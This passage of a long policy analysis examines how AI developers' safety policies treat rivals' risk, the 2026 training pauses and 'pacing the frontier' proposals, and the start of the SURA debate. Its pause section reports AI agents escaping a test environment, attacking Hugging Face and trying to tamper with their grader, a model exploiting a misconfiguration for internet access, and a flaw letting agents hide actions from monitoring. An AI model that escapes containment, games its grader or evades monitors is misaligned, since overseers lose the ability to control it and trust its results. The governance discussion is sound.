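The value of a delay depends partly on whether safety research needs frontier models, as Anthropic claims. In Tan's formula, where researchers learn at a rate of 0.5 a year, two years of research leave a 37% chance of catastrophe. Five more years at the same rate would cut that to 3%. If researchers limited to older models learned only a fifth as fast during those five years, the risk would fall to 22%. These numbers are only illustrative, but in this formula any delay lowers the risk unless researchers learn nothing from the models they already have.

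## Safety policies that take rivals' risk into account

In several safety policies written since 2023, AI developers set out what they may do if their rivals are less careful. Founders once made the relative-contribution argument in emails and interviews, and these policies have turned it into a rule that companies can follow.

### An older use of marginal risk

The term "marginal risk" became common in AI policy during a debate about open models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked how much danger a developer adds by publishing its weights, compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines. A model that gives a recipe for a poison adds little danger if the recipe is in any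 chemistry textbook. They applied this test to earlier studies of threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that the research was not good enough to show how large the marginal risk was.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the same comparison in a report on open weights. It advised the government to monitor the dangers but not to restrict publication for now.

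The comparison makes sense for a regulator, because banning a model achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But the companies' later rules concern what rivals have built or are about to build, which is much harder to check than what is in a textbook. The company that makes the comparison also benefits from the result. If the baseline includes every model already released, each release raises it, which allows the small steps that Krueger objected to.

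### From a promise to an exception

Anthropic (2023) based its first Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards at their level.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to warn Anthropic while a model was still slightly below the level of ability that worried the company. If a model triggered a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and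 consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own, and that thinking otherwise would invite a race to the bottom. It thus rejected the small-difference version of the argument. It made one exception, for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, if AI could help to stop the danger.

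The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from October 2024, had a much wider exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

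This company rule adopts the small-difference version of the argument. It could apply even if the rival was not a rogue state and had not yet crossed the threshold. Anthropic set no lower limit on its own safeguards, so they could in principle have ended up weaker than those of the rival whose carelessness it was citing. Anthropic also assumed that the rival's conduct would make its own contribution to the risk small, which it would have needed to show.

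Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) kept the footnote word for word. Its opening summary still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but didn't mention that a rival's conduct could change what counted as adequate. The exception didn't apply to how Anthropic measured risk. Anthropic still compared the help its models gave to would-be weapon makers with what people could find online in 2023, so it couldn't call a model harmless just because newer rival models were equally helpful.

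### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced the promise to pause. Anthropic explained that its old policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did, but society faces the combined risk from all developers. It called this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

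This justification relies on the safer-competitor version of the argument, while the footnote it replaced relied on the small-difference version. The new justification is more demanding because it works only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers that would set the pace without it.

The new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and separately those it thinks the whole industry should adopt to keep the risk reliably low. The two lists differ most for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer be able to make a strong case that even a leading state could not steal its model's weights and cause a catastrophe with them. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, keep records of its AI development and use AI to check them for problems. Anthropic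 says it can't commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger that would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't call the risk low, though passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, since RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

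The timing gives critics some grounds for suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. This fits both Anthropic's explanation that its thresholds were too ambiguous and the suspicion that the company changed the rule as it was about to become burdensome. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as the first announcement, although it had concluded that the threshold did not require one.

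### What still binds Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, includes some duties that apply whatever rivals do. Anthropic must keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, known as ASL-3, or replace them with equally strong ones. The existing protections include filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who can bypass them, and defences against theft. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger and explains why the benefits justify it. Its roadmap of future safety work contains public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

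If Anthropic thinks the industry's AI poses a high absolute risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by its own smaller share of that risk, its report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the decision, but if the comparison plays a major role in it, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to provide some independent oversight, must both approve the report.

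This is a real check on the relative-contribution argument, because executives who want to use it need the consent of people who don't run the company day to day. But it also gives executives a reason to play down the comparison. The policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that considers the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. Describing those risks as unavoidable implies that others will proceed, which is the premise the board and the trust most need to question.

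Anthropic promises to delay development only in the two situations below, both of which concern "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

| Situation once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | Must Anthropic delay? |
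|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have one or soon will, and there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Competitors have one or soon will, and at least one has not contained the risk | No |
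| The evidence about competitors is unclear | No automatic duty; Anthropic uses its judgement |

The third row describes the race that most people worry about. Anthropic used this situation to justify the new policy, so it deliberately set no duty there.

Even the duty in the first row can end before the safety work is finished. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of its nearest competitor, needs a year to contain the risk, and considers any lead above two months significant. If the competitor keeps up its pace, Anthropic must delay for six months and may then continue with half the work undone. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead over China for safety in much the same way. Anthropic's promise is still valuable, since a leader with no such rule might use none of its lead for safety, but it requires Anthropic to delay only while its lead remains significant.

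Under a third, broader commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any considerably better precaution a competitor adopts, if it could do so at a similar cost. It will not necessarily delay anything to match it.

Revisions since February have barely changed these conditions. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but it could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking the policy. Later that month it gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The July version clarified that a model doesn't count as highly capable if AI's acceleration of research only offsets a decline in other sources of progress, leaving overall progress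 constant. It also required that at least 200 employees receive a completely unredacted Risk Report, where the policy had previously required this for all staff with regular clearance.

The board can change any of these rules after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

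### The defence of version 3.0 and the case against it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was no longer binding itself in advance. But he argued that it had never really done so, because it could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

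Karnofsky is right about the versions from October 2024 on. But in the first version, Anthropic mentioned only an extreme emergency and expressly refused to treat rivals' risks as an excuse. Karnofsky also described the promise to pause as implied. Anthropic had used similar language in 2023, when it announced that the policy "implicitly" required a temporary pause if safety fell behind. Yet in the policy itself, Anthropic committed to pausing training before a model's abilities outstripped the measures for containing it, so people who took this as a firm promise read it correctly.

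When the policy changed, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. This is plausible if those competitors would do the same work at the same speed with less care, but less so if a pause would slow frontier AI development or change what governments do.

Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and could have prompted efforts to solve the collective action problem. They think the company would attract less attention if it released a model while admitting in a report that the risk was unacceptable. They conclude that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks,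 though they had already doubted that it would ever pause.

They also describe a change in Anthropic's default. The company used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors' were weak. Now it starts with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The old rule required the stronger safeguards when Anthropic lacked good information about its rivals, and the new one doesn't.

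Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, which by its own reasoning would make it lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep.

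Their reasoning is persuasive if Anthropic really wouldn't have paused. But a promise can make a company more likely to do something difficult, because breaking it is embarrassing. Anthropic says the need to comply with its old policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons misuse. The same pressure might have made a pause more likely. Anthropic also reports that some other companies have since adopted similar filters. If they were following its example, this is better evidence for the "race to the top" than the spread of written policies, because filters cost money and can annoy paying customers.

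Williams and Freund make two other criticisms that don't depend on whether the old promise was credible. First, if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and it seems to them to be doing less than its own reasoning calls for. Second, Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own rules without publishing more in return.

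### How other developers treat a careless rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards for a kind of capability if another frontier developer creates or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities of that kind, OpenAI's two levels of serious danger, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

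This clause is narrower than Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI can't lower its safeguards based on a forecast of what a rival is about to do, and it can't lower them to the rival's level. It must also check whether its own contribution to the risk is small, which Anthropic had assumed.

Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some safeguards do much less good if only one company adopts them. It recommended these safeguards to the industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later.

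In its framework of the same month, Meta took rivals into account less directly. It set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios. A model doesn't uniquely enable what people can already do with other tools, so Meta's thresholds can become harder to reach as rivals release more capable models. This could happen without Meta deciding to relax a safeguard or announcing a change. Meta promised to stop developing a model above the highest threshold if it couldn't reduce the danger.

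In August 2025, xAI set some limits that don't depend on rivals. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests and lied in less than half the cases on a standard honesty test. Such limits aren't necessarily strict. The honesty limit would allow a model that lied 49% of the time under pressure, which most people would not call honest.

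The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also uses comparisons between models. A company can do less work to assess a model that is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, so a rival's dangerous model doesn't qualify. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison. For most companies, the obvious choice is one of their own earlier models.

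| Policy | What a careless rival changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency | Consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Anthropic may lower required safeguards | Admit the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic need not delay for the stronger industry-wide safeguards | Board and trust approve if the comparison plays a major role |
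| OpenAI (April 2025) | OpenAI may adjust safeguards for that capability | No meaningful rise in overall risk; stay stronger than the rival |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | It may not adopt some safeguards | Largely its own judgement |
| Meta (February 2025) | A model is less likely to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Stop development above the highest threshold if the danger remains |
| xAI (August 2025) | Nothing in its numerical limits | Fixed test scores |
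| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Nothing | The reference model must itself be safe |

### When each may relax because the other has

Two developers with strong safeguards might each adopt a rule that lets them relax those safeguards only once the other has done so. If both follow the rule and can see exactly what the other does, neither relaxes, because neither may go first. If they have to guess, though, one may relax because it wrongly believes the other already has.

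Suppose that every three months each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has relaxed its safeguards. The first one to make this mistake relaxes its own, and the other may then relax too, with good reason. The chance that neither makes the mistake in two years is 0.95^16, or 44%, so there is a 56% chance that both lose their strong safeguards although neither wanted to. If they had to confirm the facts first, as OpenAI requires, and this cut the chance of a mistake to 1%, the chance that both lose their safeguards would fall to 15%. A rule that lets a company respond to what a rival is "on track" to do makes mistakes more likely.

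How much harm the second developer does by following the first depends on the danger. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year with strong safeguards and a 5% chance with weak ones. For accidents such as losing control of a model, we can treat the two companies' failures as independent. Misuse is different, because a terrorist can choose whichever model has the weaker safeguards. For the table, we assume the chance of catastrophe from misuse is 1% if both companies have strong safeguards and 5% if either has weak ones.

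| Safeguards | Total risk from independent accidents | Total risk from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 1.99% | 1% |
| One weak | 5.95% | 5% |
| Both weak | 9.75% | 5% |

When the second developer relaxes its safeguards, it adds no risk from misuse, as Anthropic assumed in its old footnote, but it adds 3.8 percentage points of accident risk, almost as much as the first developer did. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better excuse for removing a filter on questions about germs than for training a powerful model without being able to control it. Under OpenAI's condition on overall risk, a company could relax its safeguards against misuse but not those against accidents, a distinction Anthropic did not make in its footnote.

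But misuse is also the risk most likely to leave the developers stuck with weak safeguards. Once both have relaxed their safeguards, neither can lower the risk by restoring its own, because the terrorist will use the other developer's model. Each can truthfully say that its weak safeguards make no difference, even though total risk would fall from 5% to 1% if both restored them.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival prevents some of this. If two companies both make that promise, they can't both use each other as a reason to relax their safeguards, since each would have to be stricter than the other. But both could still cite a third company with hardly any safeguards and keep their own only slightly stricter. The least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone, which is what Anthropic feared would happen if it paused.

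Anthropic's current rule instead specifies when a company must become more careful. Suppose two developers follow this rule and have highly capable models, but neither has contained the risk. Neither has to delay, because neither is clearly ahead or faces a careful competitor. But if one contains the risk and can prove it, the other must delay until it has done equally well. So the rule gives a company a reason to contain the risk first if its only competitor has promised to follow. The duty to delay disappears if a third developer has a similar model and hasn't contained the risk, because Anthropic's condition requires strong evidence about all competitors.

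## The pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

Anthropic has no automatic duty to delay if even one competitor is careless, but both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. Their rivals' behavior in those weeks is the closest thing to a test of the premise that others would proceed regardless.

### What the two companies paused

In July, about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned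 run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had had milder incidents, disclosed at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October.

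Anthropic said that its next delay, unlike the previous one, was not prompted by an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first.

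Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before the pause ended (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*).

| When | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Rivals in the same weeks |
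|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
| Summer | Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Better alignment and security | OpenAI was partly paused too |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its top models | 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access | Anthropic launched Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
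| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, no incident | OpenAI had resumed frontier training on 1 October |

### Why these pauses prove little

No company is publicly known to have paused because a competitor did. That fits the premise that others would proceed anyway, but the pauses were too short to test it properly. Anthropic must have almost finished Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's September pause began. According to Daily Sabah, both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks in June, so an 11-day pause could pass without a rival changing its plans or even discussing them. Decisions about what to train next would be better evidence than releases, but companies seldom disclose them at the time.

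The pauses were also partial. Anthropic kept its smaller-scale research going, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 other employees, and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. It is unlikely to have done all that just for show, but we can't tell from these steps how much later the next model will arrive.

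OpenAI stopped to repair its own security, which gave competitors no particular reason to stop too. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered to pause for longer if others joined. Anthropic said it would extend its delay if it wasn't satisfied with its own progress by January, and it announced the delay only after starting it. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, has argued for a limited unilateral pause, but nobody tried one in 2026 that invited rivals to respond.

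A long pause could turn out better or worse than these short ones suggest. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks. If it stopped for a year and its rivals didn't, it would end up nine months behind, and its customers, investors and staff would have had time to leave. The pauses of 2026 tested neither that outcome, which defenders of participation fear, nor the critics' hope that a leading company's long stop would alarm governments into acting.

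### Proposals to slow down together

The campaign group StopTheRace.ai made a more ambitious request, asking each major AI company to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. It called a protest outside the companies' offices for 21 March. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), the group left Google DeepMind off the protest route because Demis Hassabis had already informally agreed to something similar in principle. Anthropic expressed interest, but its new safety policy stopped short of a commitment. *Open Thread 424* describes the request as reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

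In June, Anthropic warned that slowing down could let the least cautious developers catch up. It proposed a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the suspension to get ahead. That condition is harder to meet than StopTheRace.ai's, which requires only that everyone agree. Days later, OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". Both companies had just filed preliminary paperwork to go public, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told reporters that the talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing".

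A letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Amodei linked to it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which made "pacing the frontier" the industry's phrase for slowing down.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He still thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. But he argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

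His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

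Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and left the other steps to negotiation. According to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, and Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

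Altman's promise is the clearest sign in 2026 that one developer's restraint can change another's behaviour. A company that proceeds regardless of what others do would not have matched Anthropic's commitment on the day it heard of it. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying. Both companies also have intellectual property to protect, and thezvi writes that neither has since given its evaluators the full access an employee would have. Even so, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began evaluating Anthropic in October. The next month it published an estimate that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

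In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November follow-up, Amodei (2026) called for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that advances the frontier, would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. If a company produced such a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 16%, and a 90-day wait would at most double it, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

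Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have admitted that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

### The response in Washington

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September plan, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times also rejected it, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

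On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team verify the controls, submit to an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* objects that the 308-word text names no auditors, sets no deadlines and has no penalties, and that its terms are weaker than what any signatory had publicly demanded. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. The next day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they contain their agents and disclose incidents.

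The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity and said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

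These responses partly support the companies' claim that they can't coordinate without government help. They also show that voluntary safety policies relied on an assumption that was too optimistic in 2026, that evidence of danger would lead governments to intervene. The Hugging Face attack was about as clear a warning as possible short of a disaster, and the White House responded with only a voluntary accord.

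### What a conditional pause needs

In a conditional pause, a developer stops only if others do, or stops first and resumes if they don't follow. Either kind needs a definition of pausing, a way to check that developers have paused, legal permission, and a plan for dealing with developers outside the agreement.

It is hard to define what counts as a pause. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models in September, while Anthropic stopped pretraining in November but continued smaller experiments. If each had promised to pause when the other did, they could have argued about whether the condition had been met. Amodei suggested in his September plan that an agreement might limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight describe a different rule, under which a model that reaches a certain ability, such as hacking software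 unaided at some success rate, must pass set alignment tests before its developer goes further. This would be easier to apply than a general ban on research, but someone would have to write the tests.

Embedded evaluators could do much of the checking, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. They would probably notice a giant training run because it uses so much computing power, but small experiments are easier to miss. OpenAI's September pause shows that verification was still limited, since the company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked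 the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

American competition law is an obstacle to pacing agreements because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many kinds of cooperation, but they treat a bare agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight think a safety justification would probably not save a pacing agreement that a court treated this way. Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables are in a much stronger legal position. The 2014 guidance that Woodward mentioned as a model covers sharing information about cyberattacks, not agreements about the pace of development. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were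 still debating whether the companies needed special protection. A law that limited every company's pace would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with each other.

StopTheRace.ai's condition gives every AI company in the world a veto. If ten companies each had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would agree would be only 35%. An agreement among American companies is more realistic, but if Chinese companies keep their current speed, the delay gained before they catch up can only equal the American lead. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Suppose it is nine months. If the American companies halve their speed, the Chinese catch up after 18 months, when the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress, so the delay is nine months. If the Americans stop completely,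 the Chinese catch up after nine months, and the delay is the same.

An agreement limited to American companies would gain at most 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers took the lead. Amodei hopes for a year or two, which would require China to slow down as well, either willingly or because it could not buy enough chips, so he wants both talks and tight export controls. The 6-to-12-month estimate is too low if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, as Anthropic says some have tried to do, because they would then slow down when the Americans did.

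| Requirement | What existed by December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of pausing | Each company's own description of what it had stopped | A common definition |
| Verification | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, with limited access | Evaluators with full access at every frontier developer |
| Legal permission | An offer of meetings from the Justice Department | An exemption, or guidance on agreements about pace |
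| Answer to outsiders | Export controls; steps towards an incident hotline with China | A binding American law and a deal with China on pace |

### Good faith or an excuse

One reading is that the companies face a collective action problem and are behaving as developers in a stag hunt should, by giving their rivals reasons to trust them. Anthropic has opened itself to evaluators, delayed a model and asked for a law that would bind it too. In the LessWrong discussion of the delay, one commenter used the safer-competitor version of the argument to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The commenter put the chance that things go well at about 80% if Anthropic builds the technology and 60% if a rival does. That defence assumes that if Anthropic stopped alone, the chance of a good outcome with a rival building the technology wouldn't improve.

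Critics think the condition excuses the company from acting. They argue that a developer that promises to stop only when nobody can take advantage of the pause gets credit for caution and can expect never to have to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the resulting rules would crush smaller competitors. These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules. But an agreement that suits the leader may still reduce the risk, and a company that wanted only to keep its lead would not have delayed its own next model while OpenAI was free to train.

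The two sides often argue about different things, because pacing and pausing are different requests. Amodei has never offered to halt if everyone else does. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, because AI has great benefits and because he thinks it can be built safely. If every developer in the world paused, only the first of these objections would disappear. thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects he would not. If so, the conduct of rivals explains why Anthropic doesn't go more slowly, but not why it keeps building. Hassabis accepted a mutual pause in principle, so he can cite rivals as the reason Google neither slows down nor stops, though his remark was informal and doesn't commit Google to a pause.

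The 14-day waiting period fits both readings, since a company would do less alone than under a rule for everyone whether or not it was sincere. Anthropic would give better evidence by naming a condition that others could meet. For example, it could tell the Justice Department that it would wait the full 60 days if OpenAI and Google had to do the same, and ask what form such a commitment could legally take. OpenAI and Google would then have to accept or refuse in public, and if they accepted, Anthropic would have to wait.

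## The dispute over whether the most careful company should stop alone

In November 2026 Amodei delayed one model by a few weeks and rejected a longer pause. That month, other people who fear extinction from AI were arguing about whether a careful company should stop completely, even if nobody else does. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had started the argument with the post *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness".

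### Alexander's order of preference

Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who also writes as thezvi, quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. It has three parts, all about people who are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem:

- An alignment-pilled company must stop, whether or not it expects the race to continue without it.
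- Alignment-pilled employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- An alignment-pilled country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects a country such as China to carry on.

Alexander objects that SURA's supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He does not object to pausing as such. In an older dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he made fun of an opponent who treats every proposal for a mutual pause as a plan to let China win. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is one that the companies most concerned about alignment arrange among themselves.

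Alexander uses "Plan A" for efforts to get a global pause and "Plan C" for what to do without one. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C in four steps:

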